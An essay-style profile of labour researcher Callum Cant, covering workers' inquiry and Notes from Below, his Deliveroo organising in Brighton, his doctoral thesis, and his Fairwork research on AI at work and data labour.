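# Callum Cant: from Deliveroo courier to labour researcher and union organiser

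## Career in outline, workers' inquiry and Notes from Below

Callum Cant is a British writer, labour researcher and trade union organiser. He writes about workplace organising, working-class history and platform labour, meaning work that a company assigns and pays for through an app or website, usually by the task and without giving the worker employee status. He is an industrial organiser with the National Education Union, according to the *About* page of his website, Strategy of Refusal. He is also a founding editor of Notes from Below, a socialist journal that publishes workers' accounts of their own jobs.

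His working life runs roughly as follows:

- In 2016 he started riding for the food delivery company Deliveroo in Brighton, the subject of his first book, *Riding for Deliveroo* (2019).
- In 2020 he completed a doctorate on low-paid service work at the University of West London.
- From 1 October 2021 to 24 November 2023, by the dates on the University of Essex's *Dr Callum Cant* page, he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, where he studied AI and working conditions.
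- He then taught management at Essex Business School as a senior lecturer, a post he has since left.
- By late 2026 he was working for the National Education Union, and his co-written history of the 1926 General Strike, *The Future in Our Past*, had come out the same year.

Cant broke off his doctoral research to work on the 2019 general election as digital communications team lead for Momentum, the organisation that formed around support for Jeremy Corbyn as Labour leader, according to Olsen (2021) in *Callum Cant*, a university profile. Joe Todd was head of communications during that campaign (openDemocracy, *Inside Momentum's plan to defy the polls and make Corbyn PM*), and Cant held that post later, in 2020–21. In *Now the Dust has Settled*, Cant (2023) wrote that four years of Corbynism had never produced the independent working-class power that its programme would have needed. He and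 his fellow editors had been trying since 2018 to build that power, starting in workplaces, through workers' inquiry.

### Workers' inquiry

Workers' inquiry is the study of work from the workers' point of view. Researchers do it with workers, or workers do it themselves, to help workers organise.

The name comes from Karl Marx. In 1880 a French journal, *La Revue socialiste*, asked him to draft a questionnaire for French workers, and he produced 101 questions. Asad Haider and Salar Mohandesi, in Viewpoint Magazine's *Workers' Inquiry* (2013), note that the questions progress from the trade, the workforce and conditions in the shop, in roughly the first quarter, to oppression, "resistance associations" and strikes in the last. Marx explained in his preface that he was asking only workers because only they could describe their troubles with full knowledge, and only they could apply the remedy.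 The second reason doesn't follow from the first, since someone may know exactly what is wrong with a job and be unable to change it. From the start, then, the questionnaire was a way to collect facts and perhaps also to stir up the workers who supplied them.

In his doctoral thesis, *We are a service class*, Cant (2020) follows the tension between those uses through the later history. In 1947 an American Marxist group published *The American Worker*. In it, Phil Singer described life in a car factory, including the machine oil on people's clothes and the informal timing of smoke breaks, and Grace Lee Boggs added a theoretical essay. A French group translated it in 1949. Danilo Montaldi, a dissident Italian communist, translated it again in 1954, and from there the idea reached the current that most shaped Cant's approach.

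This was workerism (*operaismo*), which grew up around the journal *Quaderni Rossi* ("Red Notebooks") at the start of the 1960s. The workerists thought that the parties and unions of the left had lost touch with the factories, so they went to the car maker FIAT in Turin to investigate. The left-wing union confederation CGIL had suffered a heavy defeat at FIAT in 1955, and the place looked quiet. The researchers interviewed workers, took notes on how particular workshops ran, and discussed the results in seminars. One of them, Romano Alquati, identified a group of young workers who disdained the unions but were ready to fight, and in 1960 he predicted that open conflict would return. Outsiders found this outlandish. In 1962 FIAT had its first big strikes for years, and when a smaller union confederation signed a separate deal with management, hundreds of workers besieged the confederation's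 offices. Cant judges that events proved Alquati "at least partially sound", which seems fair given that he made only one forecast and didn't say when the conflict would come.

Notes from Below also still uses a distinction the Italians drew between two kinds of inquiry. In an inquiry "from above", outsiders study a workforce with standard tools such as surveys and interviews. In an inquiry "from below", or co-research, workers lead the investigation. The two camps in *Quaderni Rossi* stressed the difference. Vittorio Reiser, who belonged to the "from above" camp, later said that the choice depended on access, because co-research is better but requires that you already know the workers. Cant adds that an inquiry from above can turn into co-research when a survey leads to an interview, then to a political discussion, and then to a jointly written leaflet and a meeting. He also notes that Alquati,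 who championed co-research, got most of his material from interviews with union activists.

Workers' inquiry uses ordinary tools, and it differs from participant observation, in which a researcher joins a group in order to describe it, mostly in its purpose and in what happens to the findings. Frederick Taylor, the founder of scientific management, also learned about work from inside a factory, the Midvale steel works, but he used what he learned to stop workers from deliberately going slow. By contrast, a history of English inquiries in *Workers' Inquiry* (2026), the 27th issue of Notes from Below, describes four activists from the women's liberation movement who took jobs in the 1970s at the Lesney toy car factory in Hackney, where most of the 2,800 workers were women. They questioned their workmates, wrote up what they heard about unequal pay, racism and a union that men dominated, and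 handed it out at the factory gates as a newsletter. An ethnographer would more likely have published the findings for other ethnographers. The distinction isn't sharp, though, and Cant treats the British workplace sociology of about 1971 to 1985, much of it ethnographic, as a close relative from which inquiry can learn.

The academic study of the labour process (how employers organise and control work) is closer still to workers' inquiry. It took off with Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), and much of it concerns managerial control. *Braverman and Class Composition* (Woodcock, Briley and colleagues, 2026), which Cant co-wrote, criticises the field for cutting itself off from Braverman's politics. It cites Paul Thompson, a leading figure in the field, who wants it to become a "normal science" and to drop Marx's expectation that workers will overthrow capitalism. Woodcock,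 Briley and colleagues want to understand how workers come to fight over their conditions, and to help them in that fight.

### Class composition

Class composition is the framework for sorting an inquiry's findings. It describes how workers are organised. Technical composition is how the job organises them, including tasks, tools, supervision and pay. Social composition is how life outside the job organises them, including housing, migration status, childcare and commuting. Political composition is how they are organised by their own struggles, including unions, strikes, group chats and small refusals that never reach a union.

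The Italians had only the technical and political parts. Notes from Below's editors added the social part in *The Workers' Inquiry and Social Composition* (2018), taking up a proposal by Seth Wheeler and Jessica Thorne. Their argument rests on two formulas from Marx. Capital moves in the circuit M–C–M′: an employer lays out money (M), has workers make a commodity (C), and sells it for more money (M′). Technical composition belongs to the middle of that circuit, where the work is done. Workers follow a different circuit, C–M–C. They sell their capacity to work (C) for a wage (M) and spend it on the food and rent (C) that let them return to work the next day. An analysis of the first circuit alone leaves out workers' lives after the shift ends. Jamie Woodcock, another of the editors, says the practical prompt was that inquiries with Deliveroo riders kept finding migrant networks that the technical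 side could not explain.

The guide to inquiry in Issue 27 uses Uber drivers in London as its example. Uber started there in 2012 with drivers on self-employed contracts, managed them through an app and paid them bonuses for recruiting others. These arrangements are the technical composition. Drivers recruited from their own communities, so the workforce consisted of people who already knew one another, which is the social composition. When Uber then cut pay, drivers who had brought in friends and relatives felt responsible and formed associations and unions. Because they were nominally self-employed, they could strike without the notice legally required of ordinary employees. They also challenged their contracts in court and won. All of this is political composition, and it changed the technical composition in turn.

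The guide ends the story with Uber employing drivers directly, which overstates the result. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that the drivers were "workers", an intermediate status in British law that brings the minimum wage and holiday pay but falls short of employment. The rest of the example does show how the scheme is useful, because a bonus that Uber designed to fill cars also gave drivers the contacts through which they organised against the company. A study of the app alone would probably have missed that.

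It is less clear how much the scheme can predict. The editors say that technical and social conditions lay the basis for political composition, but that the "leap" from one to the other is neither mechanical nor predictable. This avoids crude determinism, but it also makes almost any outcome, including none, compatible with the conditions they describe. I think class composition is more useful for asking good questions about a workplace than for predicting what will happen there. The guide presents it in roughly this way, as a framework for sorting findings, and acknowledges that the technical and the social are hard to separate in people's lives.

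### The journal

Notes from Below began in January 2018. *Why do inquiry today?* (2026), the editorial of Issue 27, describes two frustrations behind it: a disorganised and disconnected working class, and a revolutionary left whose small parties treated workers as recruits or as an object in need of leadership. Nine editors appear in that issue: Cant, Woodcock, Lydia Hughes, Wendy Liu, Sai Englert, Dante Philp, George Briley, Roberto Mozzachiodi and a contributor who signs as Matthew. Subscribers at £5 get three print issues a year, and each copy pays for at least two free ones for workers in dispute.

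The guide suggests starting an article as a daily diary of tasks, equipment and rows with the boss, written a paragraph at a time. It says the details people leave out as boring are usually worth keeping. Workers might then interview colleagues or meet as a group and record the discussion. When they have enough to share, they edit the notes into a single text, anonymously if they like, and the editors discuss publishing it. Most issues collect such pieces on one sector. Those listed on Strategy of Refusal's *Journal* page include an issue on food (2023), with pieces by farmworkers, chefs and supermarket staff, one on infrastructure (2025), with pieces by miners and tube drivers, and one on nurseries, schools and universities (2026). Guest editors put together the 2025 issue on arts and culture.

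Cant's articles for the journal go well beyond couriers and include reports on fast-food strikes in 2018, an inquiry into the community union ACORN, a map of the 2022 strikes at Amazon and, with Briley, a study of the hospitality trade. He and Woodcock also released a podcast about precarious work on the journal's first day. Red Medicine's *Workers Inquiry in the Care Economy w/ Callum Cant* introduces him as host of the Notes from Below podcast, and Strategy of Refusal has 22 audio episodes, including an hour with a teaching assistant in a south London school who was campaigning against surveillance and a rising workload. He also co-wrote *Workers' Inquiry* (Cant, Karlidag and colleagues, 2025), a users' guide to the method for an academic handbook on digital labour.

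Issue 27, dated May 2026, is the editors' fullest current statement of their aims. They want a communist revolution that workers carry out for themselves, and they think inquiry would be useful in it for more than agitation. Their example is a bus. One wheel needs bearings, ball joints, a tyre and many other parts, and the knowledge of how to make and move them is spread among workers who never meet. Anyone who hoped to run an economy without its present owners would have to pool that knowledge. The editors' nearer aims are more modest, such as a WhatsApp group that links active union reps in one branch, or an industry-wide network of rank-and-file members (ordinary union members rather than officials and leaders).

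The issue also contains some dissent about method. Paulo Galo, a Brazilian organiser of delivery riders, distrusts questionnaires because they make people feel like informers. His group spent days playing football and sharing meals with residents of one district of Rome before learning how much organised crime mattered there. He also did not want the inquiry to end in a written document, since it might become evidence against someone. His own project makes short videos.

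### Research that takes sides

Practitioners of workers' inquiry don't claim to be neutral. Figiel, Shukaitis and Walker, in *The politics of workers' inquiry*, describe the practice as mapping class relations "not as a disinterested investigation" but to deepen the conflict. The obvious worry is that people who look for militancy will find it, and Thompson and Frederick Harry Pitts raised a version of this in 2023. They wrote that workerists tend to infer a coherent new class actor from every change in management, and that blurring the boundary between research and political intervention may damage the "plausibility and legitimacy" of the result.

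Woodcock and colleagues reply that producing knowledge is always political, and that claiming to be non-political is itself a political statement. They concede that their work may not count as legitimate in a strict academic sense, but say they are not seeking acceptance by universities. They add that research tied to organising can find out things that conventional research cannot. Their reply adequately defends the legitimacy of their work but is a much weaker defence of its plausibility, because other researchers' bias is no evidence that one's own findings are right.

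In Issue 27, Matthew, Briley and Philp close their history of English inquiries by warning their own side that inquiry cannot just affirm "what we already hope to find". They criticise the habit of chasing moments of militancy while ignoring exhaustion and defeat. They apply this criticism to Big Flame, a revolutionary group they admire, which organised at Ford's British plants in the 1970s. Big Flame refused to build a presence among the shop stewards, the workplace representatives of the official unions, so it recruited few experienced trade unionists and its factory groups fell apart. Cant similarly criticises a 1952 American inquiry for claiming that the working class now saw union officials as its enemy. He remarks that if every section of the class had believed that, one might have expected an insurrection. He concludes that his own research should put collecting evidence ahead of agitation.

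It is harder to judge how much the warning affects practice. The guide lists an absence of resistance as worth recording, but one of its questions for workers, "How do we express our discontent?", assumes that there is some. Mozzachiodi adds in the same issue that workers' accounts of their jobs are never raw experience, because people interpret their work through ideas they have picked up from managers, newspapers and each other. His remedy, taken from the French Marxist Louis Althusser, is for the militant and the worker to question each other's assumptions. That would help with what a given account leaves out, but it can't do much about which workplaces get written about. People who write for a journal of workplace militants have mostly decided already that their workplace is worth fighting over, and quiet workplaces where nobody kept a diary do not appear in it.

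## Deliveroo in Brighton and the doctorate

Food delivery looked like one of those quiet workplaces until August 2016. Deliveroo, which started in London in 2013, treats its riders, many of them migrants, as self-employed, so they have no guaranteed minimum wage. That month it told London riders that it would replace their £7 an hour plus £1 a delivery with a flat £3.75 a delivery. Hundreds logged out of the app, rode to its head office and stayed on strike for about a week. Cant, who was bored in his office job, was watching videos of the strike. He recalled in Failed Architecture's *Riding for Deliveroo w/Callum Cant (pt.1)* that he rang a trade unionist who was there to ask how it had come about, and the man couldn't explain it either.

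He signed up as a cyclist in Brighton that summer and fitted his shifts around other work. He delivered food, compared notes with other riders on the bench where they waited, and helped to organise strikes and a union branch. Reviewers of his resulting book, *Riding for Deliveroo*, say he did the job for eight months. But he wrote in VICE's *Riding for Deliveroo Made Me Fight for the Future of Work* that he rode part-time until May 2018, which is closer to two years unless he took long breaks.

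### One delivery

Deliveroo had no supervisors on Brighton's streets. Its software assigned the work, tracked the riders and told them where to go next. This is algorithmic management, which Cant describes as programs doing what people would normally expect of a human manager. Older courier firms used a dispatcher on the phone. Cant has described the process several times, and a London rider who goes by Facility Waters described a whole shift with Jamie Woodcock in Viewpoint Magazine (2017). Put together, their accounts of one delivery run like this:

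1. The rider logs in and selects "available for orders". The software takes the rider's location into account, but riders can't see how. One theory in Brighton was that it checked positions every five seconds and picked whoever was closest to the restaurant.
2. An order comes up, and the rider learns which restaurant to go to. In London the only button was "accept". Riders who didn't want the job had to ignore the alerts for a few minutes until the software gave it to someone else, and they suspected that this counted against them.
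3. At the restaurant the rider confirms arrival and sees the order number. It may turn out to be a "stacked" order, meaning two deliveries at once. Getting out of it meant 5 to 20 minutes on hold to a support line and a note on the rider's record.
4. The rider waits for the food. In Brighton this time was unpaid.
5. With the food in the bag, the rider swipes to the next screen and sees the customer's address for the first time. In Brighton it was often up a steep hill.
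6. The rider hands over the food and confirms the delivery. The app then sends the rider back to the zone centre, a waiting point near the restaurants.

Riders could refuse a job most easily at the second step, when they knew least about it. By the time they saw the customer's address, they had already cycled to the restaurant and perhaps waited there for ten minutes, so backing out would have wasted that time and effort. Deliveroo has since changed when riders see the address.

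Riders did choose their own route and pace. Cant enjoyed beating Google Maps across town, and he liked not having to polish glasses to look busy, as he had in kitchen work. But nobody needed to tell him to hurry, because he earned nothing between deliveries. He took risks in traffic he would never have taken on the way to his day job. A person did sometimes intervene. When a pizza restaurant kept Waters waiting for over 40 minutes, a support worker phoned to ask why the dot on the customer's map wasn't moving. Waters delivered the cold pizza and told the customer how to get a refund.

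### Pay by the drop

Deliveroo paid £4 a delivery in Brighton, slightly more than the £3.75 in London that Cant reports in *Riding for Deliveroo*. With no hourly rate, a rider's earnings depend on how many orders come in and how many riders share them:

hourly earnings = fee × (orders per hour ÷ riders logged in)

Suppose customers in one part of town place 60 orders an hour. The numbers are only an illustration, but the two fees are the real fee and the one riders later demanded.

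| Riders sharing 60 orders | Orders each per hour | Earnings at £4 | Earnings at £5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | £12 | £15 |
| 60 | 1 | £4 | £5 |

At £4 a delivery, Deliveroo pays £240 in fees for 60 orders an hour, whether 20 riders share them or 60. Extra riders cost the company almost nothing and shorten customers' waits, but they leave fewer orders for each rider. The minimum wage for employees aged 25 and over was then £7.20 an hour. A rider needed 1.8 deliveries an hour to match it, before paying for repairs and phone data.

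The lower row is close to what some riders reported. A rider called Guy told Brighton and Hove News that over-recruitment had made earnings of £4 an hour fairly common, especially on weekdays. Cant (2017) wrote in *I’m a Deliveroo rider. Collective action is the only way* that he had made £12 between midday and 7pm one Saturday. That is three deliveries in seven hours, or £1.71 an hour. An accident the month before had cost him over £200 in lost work and repairs. Deliveroo called the pay claims baseless and told the cycling site road.cc that its Brighton riders earned more than the living wage on average. Both sides may have been right, since busy Friday evenings can raise the average even if riders earn little on many afternoons.

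### The strikes of 2017

In November 2016 riders started handing out the *Rebel Roo*, a bulletin about strikes and pay at Deliveroo. The following January twenty workers met a representative of the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB) at a left-wing social centre. The IWGB, a small union of about 3,500 members, was outside the Trades Union Congress and already had a couriers' branch in London. They agreed on a slow campaign in which riders would present demands and threaten to cover the logos on their uniforms, which would deprive Deliveroo of some free advertising.

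Brazilian riders in a group chat decided to strike instead and forwarded the call to other chats. The new union activists, including Cant, quickly decided to back it. On 4 February 2017 riders stopped work and met in Jubilee Square. In his thesis Cant puts the crowd at over a hundred, but at the time he wrote that forty riders had agreed on the demands. He estimated that the strike cut orders by about half. Benfield (2017) reported in *5 Things You Need to Know About the Latest Industrial Action* that riders voted unanimously to join the IWGB and gave Deliveroo two weeks to respond. They wanted £5 a delivery, a freeze on hiring and no punishment of strikers.

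Cant counts the last two as won. Within the two weeks, Deliveroo told riders that it had stopped recruiting in the area, although it said this had nothing to do with the union's deadline. His thesis places the freeze after the demonstrations that followed the strike, but his 2017 article places it before them, and the article is more likely to be right because it was written earlier. The timing is consistent with a concession but doesn't prove that it was one. The freeze may have been worth more than the demand that riders lost. In the table, a £5 fee raises pay by a quarter, while going from one order an hour to two would double it.

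Deliveroo kept the fee at £4 but offered temporary "boosts" more often. Caroline Lucas, a local MP, and John McDonnell, then Labour's shadow chancellor, both backed the campaign (Wadsworth, 2017, *Deliveroo drivers renew threat of action over no pay deal*). Riders and supporters held mass bike rides, but fewer riders came to each one. The last was on May Day, and the branch dropped the £5 demand shortly after the Conservatives won the general election in June. Within six months of the first strike, the branch was almost inactive. But over 50 riders struck again on 25 November, reportedly led by non-unionised migrants (labournet.tv, *Deliveroo living wage campaign in Brighton*).

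Cant's explanation is that riders were already using their group chats to do a union's job. They could call a strike in an evening, and Deliveroo usually responded by raising fees temporarily, without negotiating. He describes this with the historian Eric Hobsbawm's phrase about the Luddites, "collective bargaining by riot". The union branch needed people who would stay, but it failed to recruit the most respected migrant moped riders, who worked the longest hours. Cant thinks migrant riders without secure immigration status would join a strike with their faces covered but saw a union role as a different kind of risk.

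This is plausible, but he couldn't check it. The Deliveroo chapter of his thesis draws on his own experience and on interviews with two union activists, one in Brighton and one in Bristol. He says openly that he had no access to the moped riders and didn't speak their languages, so he reasons about them from theory and from research done elsewhere.

### Can app workers organise?

Cant says that before 2016 he had assumed, like others around him, that platform workers couldn't fight for better pay. *Riding for Deliveroo* argues that the job itself gave them the means. Deliveroo wanted riders near the restaurants, so it made them wait together. They got talking and set up WhatsApp groups that the company didn't monitor. There was no manager to calm people down or single out troublemakers. Like Uber's drivers, riders could strike without notice by logging out. Cant calls the result "invisible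 organisation", a term he takes from Romano Alquati, the researcher who had predicted the unrest at FIAT.

Reviewers mostly accepted this part. Pannini (2020), in *Book review*, recommended the book as accessible. The reviewer for UnHerd, who had driven for Uber for about three months to research a book on low-paid work, thought Cant had demolished the idea that migrants and gig workers can't unionise. But the reviewer also thought Cant got carried away when he moved from a pay dispute to socialism, and objected that central planning would conflict with workers' control of each workplace.

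Mika (2023), in *Laboratoria walki klas. O stosunkach klasowych w platformach pracy na żądanie*, praised the fieldwork and the attention to organising but argued that Cant, though competent with Marxist concepts, never tests or develops them. Mika's best example is the Brazilian moped riders, who were the most militant Deliveroo workers in England in 2018 and also shared support in their chats for Jair Bolsonaro, the far-right candidate for president of Brazil. Cant concludes that a movement of such different people is bound to be diverse, which is a thin answer from a writer who expects struggles at work to change people's politics.

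Later evidence supports the claim that riders can stop work together. *Platform Worker Organising at Deliveroo in the UK* (Woodcock and Cant, 2022) cites Cant's earlier count of 41 incidents of resistance at food platforms in seven European countries in the 18 months after the London strike. It also cites his rough estimate that Deliveroo lost 42% more working days to strikes per worker than the UK workforce as a whole in the year from September 2016. That difference is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because British strike levels were close to a historic low. In a separate study, Simon Joyce and colleagues recorded 527 incidents at food platforms in 36 countries between January 2017 and May 2020, over a quarter of them at Deliveroo.

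Lasting gains are much harder to find. Woodcock and Cant sort the British campaigns into five kinds and are frank about how little each achieved:

- Wildcat strikes, which workers start without a union's formal authorisation, spread quickly and still happen. The London strike of 2016 kept the hourly rate for existing riders, but Deliveroo later abolished it across the city.
- International networks let couriers swap tactics but brought few concrete victories.
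- Union organising ran up against turnover. Riders stay for ten months on average, so a branch keeps losing its activists. The IWGB did get some riders back onto the app after Deliveroo had removed them.
- The legal campaign sought "worker" status and union recognition, and lost at every appeal.
- Pressure on investors peaked when Deliveroo sold shares to the public in 2021. An investigation had found some riders earning as little as £2 an hour, and several large investors stayed away, citing workers' rights. The shares fell by as much as 31%.

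The share sale is the most striking of these, but it is hard to say how much of the fall the riders caused. Prospect points out that Deliveroo had never made a profit. The fall did not raise any rider's fee, although Deliveroo has since introduced limited sick pay and one-off payments to new parents. Woodcock and Cant believe it wouldn't have done so without the campaigns.

In response to the union's legal arguments, Deliveroo added a reject button to the app and a clause that lets riders send someone else in their place. Woodcock and Cant list both among the improvements that riders won. In November 2023, however, the Supreme Court relied heavily on that freedom to send a substitute when it ruled against the IWGB. It held that riders were not in an employment relationship, and so could not use the trade union rights in the European Convention on Human Rights to make Deliveroo bargain with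 their union. Riders could still strike, and Deliveroo could still choose to recognise a union, as it had in 2022 with the GMB, which is far larger than the IWGB. In his thesis, Cant had already called the substitution clause mostly nonsensical as a contract term and said that one of its main functions was to defend Deliveroo against claims of employment. He had also told Huck's *Fighting Deliveroo* in 2019 that he saw more potential power in a strike than in a legal case.

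The clause has also led riders with the right to work in Britain to rent their accounts to people without it and take a cut, which gives Deliveroo cheap labour that it can deny knowing about. Children have rented accounts too. Fortune (2024) reported on Leo, who started at 15 and died at 17 while riding a rented motorbike. Deliveroo has started registering substitutes and checking their identity and right to work. These checks should keep children off the app, but they will also cut off migrants who have few other ways to earn and who, according to Cant, led many of the strikes.

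Riders struck again in early 2024. In *Long days, longer battles*, published in Vittles, Cant describes people living on cheap frozen food and working longer days for the same money. Seven years of strikes had shown that couriers could organise a stoppage almost at will, but the least they could earn per delivery had fallen from a flat £4 in 2017 to £2.90. The two fees aren't quite comparable, since longer trips pay more than the minimum. Prices had also risen by more than a quarter since 2017, so a rider would have needed about £5 a delivery, the sum the Brighton strikers had asked for, just to match the value of the old £4.

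### The thesis

In his doctoral thesis, which he finished in August 2020, Cant goes beyond Deliveroo and asks how the long decline of the British workers' movement might end. He looks for an answer among young, low-paid service workers who have no connection to unions. His supervisors were Helen Hester, a professor of gender, technology and cultural politics; Jeremy Strong, a professor of literature and film; and Woodcock, then at the Open University.

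The first half of the thesis develops the three-part model of class composition. The second half reports inquiries at three Brighton workplaces: a call centre he calls FinServ, Deliveroo, and two Wetherspoon pubs. Only the Deliveroo chapter is mainly about platforms. It takes up 36 of roughly 380 pages, and over a third of it is a theoretical discussion of migration and border control. The book is the better source on what the courier's job was like, because the chapter focuses on why the union branch didn't last.

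The attempt to organise at FinServ failed. The company combined close technical monitoring with a good deal of team spirit, and managers set up and ran the work groups, so staff had no groups of their own in which to plan anything. Cant's main contact, a committed activist called Tom, found no way round this. The research stalled too, because Cant depended on the organising for access. He concludes that his method suits "hot" inquiry, in workplaces where a dispute is already under way, and that quiet workplaces need "cold" methods such as taking a job there and observing.

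Wetherspoon was the successful case and the best documented. Cant interviewed seventeen workers over eighteen months, some of them up to six times, and read Marx with two of them. According to *Fast food shutdown* (Cant and Woodcock, 2020), the dispute began in late 2017 at a pub with more than 50 staff, where a small group felt that supervisors were drawing up the rota without regard for people's circumstances. They started a campaign with their existing circle of workmates and contacted the bakers' union, BFAWU, which had recently run strikes at McDonald's. At first the union did little more than tell them to recruit. In October 2018 they held the first strike in Wetherspoon's history, as part of the Fast Food Shutdown, a joint day of action by service workers with different employers.

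Cant concludes from the three cases that low-paid service work already has many of the conditions for a revival but lacks a "subjective spark". He thinks the minority of workers with militant politics could supply it by agitating among their colleagues. The pubs fit this view well. Deliveroo fits it less well, since the Brazilian riders who called the first strike were outside the circle of union activists, and the activists then failed to sustain the campaign. FinServ counts against it, because Tom was the kind of militant Cant has in mind. Cant writes that in some workplaces self-organisation has decayed too far for convinced militants to reverse the decline quickly.

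## Oxford, Fairwork and the work on AI with James Muldoon and Mark Graham

Cant worked at the Oxford Internet Institute for Fairwork, a research project that scores companies on how they treat their workers. His research on AI there often depended on companies agreeing to let him in, whereas he had only needed to sign up as a rider to study Deliveroo.

Fairwork's director, Mark Graham, is Professor of Internet Geography at the institute. According to the publisher Canongate, he has studied the global market in digital labour since the first undersea internet cables reached Kenya in 2009. James Muldoon, of the University of Essex, researches how AI and online platforms could serve the public. His recent work extends beyond labour. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2026) uses ChatGPT to trace a supply chain from infrastructure and data preparation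 to deployment and electronic waste.

Graham brought to their joint work fieldwork on outsourcing and remote work that goes back to 2010, long before Cant joined. Muldoon is first author of the group's two articles on data work, which don't list each author's contribution. Cant led the project on principles for AI at work.

### How Fairwork scores a company

Fairwork's five principles cover pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each is worth two points, and a company can't earn the second without the first. Under pay, for example, the first point requires the local minimum wage for every hour worked, and the second requires a living wage. Graham told NU-Q Views that the standards are the same in every country, though the amount of a living wage varies.

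Fairwork (2025) describes its scoring procedure in its second assessment of Sama, a company that prepares data for AI in Kenya and Uganda. Researchers read public information about the company, question its managers and interview workers for about an hour each, paying them for their time. They draft a score, and outside reviewers score the same evidence independently. The company then sees the result and can send more evidence or change its policies before the score becomes final. Fairwork withholds a point when it lacks proof of good treatment, even if it has no proof of bad treatment.

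In Notes from Below's terms, this is inquiry from above. It can reach workplaces where nobody is organising, but the scores work mainly by embarrassing companies in front of clients and investors.

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that promotes responsible AI and became part of the OECD's work in 2024, funded Cant's project, "AI for Fair Work". In 2022 the team spent a year consulting organisations including Uber, Microsoft, the International Labour Organization and an international federation of transport unions, according to Fairwork. It published ten principles that November in GPAI's *AI for Fair Work* (2022). Cant, Graham and colleagues then tried out the principles at Amazon in the UK and at Sama, as they describe in *AI for Fair Work: From principles to practices*. People in the two workplaces kept raising pay, contracts, management and representation,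 so the team rewrote the principles around those subjects.

Cant's research on AI covers both people managed by algorithms, such as Amazon's staff, and people who do some of the work that makes AI possible, such as Sama's staff. Deliveroo's riders also work under algorithmic management.

### Rules for AI at work

Cole, Cant and colleagues (2022) criticised existing AI ethics in *Politics by Automatic Means?*, the project's first publication. Matthew Cole led the writing, and Cant did the second-largest share and wrote up the principles. Their argument runs as follows:

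1. Guidelines on AI ethics mostly ignore jobs. They protect people as citizens and consumers, through rules on privacy, transparency and bias. A database search for "AI ethics" returned 2,922 results, but only 58 social science publications dealt with AI ethics in work and employment.
2. The guidelines usually concern how to build a system well and skip the question of whether to build it. After Amazon scrapped a CV-scoring tool that was biased against women, much of the discussion was about designing better hiring software. Few people asked whether software should score applicants at all.
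3. AI at work continues an older contest over control. An employer who can watch workers cheaply and replace them easily tends to rely on punishment instead of rewards, and AI makes watching cheaper. Uber used face recognition to check its drivers' identity, and many non-white drivers lost access to the app because the software failed to recognise them.
4. Employers and workers can both endorse "fairness" and mean different things by it, because their interests partly conflict. IBM's guide to ethical AI reduces fairness to avoiding algorithmic bias, and leaves out low pay, deskilling and job losses.
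5. A company that writes its own rules can break them at little cost. Google set up an outside ethics council in 2019 and disbanded it about a week later.
6. Principles therefore need enforcement from outside the company.

The database search is the weakest part of the paper, since plenty of research on software and working conditions never uses the phrase "AI ethics", but the case for outside enforcement doesn't depend on the search.

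The article lists nine draft principles. The first is decent work, which employers should also demand of their suppliers. Workers should get an explanation of how AI affects their jobs and be able to appeal against its decisions. Employers should collect as little data as possible, avoid using AI to speed up work or spy on staff, and involve workers in redesigning jobs. The last is collective bargaining, which the authors also propose as the main way to enforce the others.

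Cole and colleagues don't think principles achieve much without worker power. They regard law as the best form of enforcement, but few people get to shape it. Bargaining lets workers settle the details of a particular system, ideally before the employer installs it. Outside ratings can also help if the raters are willing to confront companies. Where there is no union, Cole and colleagues suggest an anonymous consultation, which employers must not use to keep a union out.

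Their two examples support this ranking. At H&M in Germany, shop workers who were concerned about tracking technology and algorithmic management used their works council, which has legal rights over such decisions, to delay the technology until further talks. After low Fairwork scores in Ecuador and Ghana, the delivery company Glovo promised couriers a living wage for the hours they were logged in, safety equipment and a formal appeals process. Glovo's couriers were promised more concrete benefits, but H&M's staff could delay a decision without managers' agreement, while Glovo chose which of Fairwork's suggestions to accept.

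The workers who most need enforcement often have no union to bargain through. Bargaining could bind an employer to principles, but it's unclear how Deliveroo riders, whose union branch had faded within months, would get an employer to negotiate.

The article also contains Cant's clearest co-written statement about AI as a technology. Cole and colleagues criticise "AI inflationism", the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's term for unsupported claims about the speed of progress. They treat planning for a technological singularity, in which people merge with machines and become vastly more intelligent, as a distraction from harms workers already face. They also wrote that the most advanced systems of the time, such as GPT-3, had "near-zero general applicability". That description is badly out of date, because a single model can now write software, do research-level mathematics and hold a conversation.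 The harms to workers are just as real if AI is powerful, so this part of the argument still holds. The advice to focus on current systems is harder to defend when those systems change so much in four years.

### The work of preparing data

Before an AI system can learn to recognise pedestrians, somebody has to mark them in the images it learns from. In *A typology of artificial intelligence data work*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2024) count this as AI data work, which they define as the human labour of preparing datasets and checking what models produce. They exclude the engineers who design models, and the content moderators who remove posts from social media, unless the moderators' decisions feed into AI.

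Earlier writers had used "microwork", "ghost work" and "crowdwork" for overlapping parts of this labour. Muldoon and colleagues think those terms hide who employs the workers, so they sort the organisations by employment and by specialism:

| Who organises the work | Self-employed workers online | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Outside firm offering many services | General platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk | General outsourcing company |
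| Outside firm specialising in AI data | AI data platform, such as Appen | AI data outsourcing company, such as Sama |
| The AI company itself | Internal platform, such as Microsoft's UHRS | In-house data staff |

They also divide the work into stages. Workers may collect images, then they or their software pick out the most useful ones. Annotators draw boxes or exact outlines around cars, people and road signs. Quality analysts check a sample, and the client's engineers train the model. Data workers may then correct the model's mistakes, which supplies material for another round. Sama's projects had to be at least 95% accurate, and some clients making self-driving cars wanted 98% or 99%.

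The table is useful because the workers in each column have different means of fighting back. People who do platform tasks from home, often in different countries, can't easily picket. Employees of an outsourcing company share a building where all the stages that data workers handle can take place, so a strike could interrupt a client's whole project. Cant had made a similar point about riders whom Deliveroo gathered outside restaurants. Muldoon and colleagues call this a "potential lever", but workers at Sama had good reasons to be afraid to use it.

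### Sama and impact sourcing

Leila Janah founded Sama as a non-profit in 2008 to give digital work to people in poverty. She helped develop impact sourcing, which is outsourcing presented as a social benefit because it hires people from poor communities. Sama later became a for-profit company and raised about $85 million from investors, but it still advertised living wages, secure jobs and an "ethical AI" supply chain.

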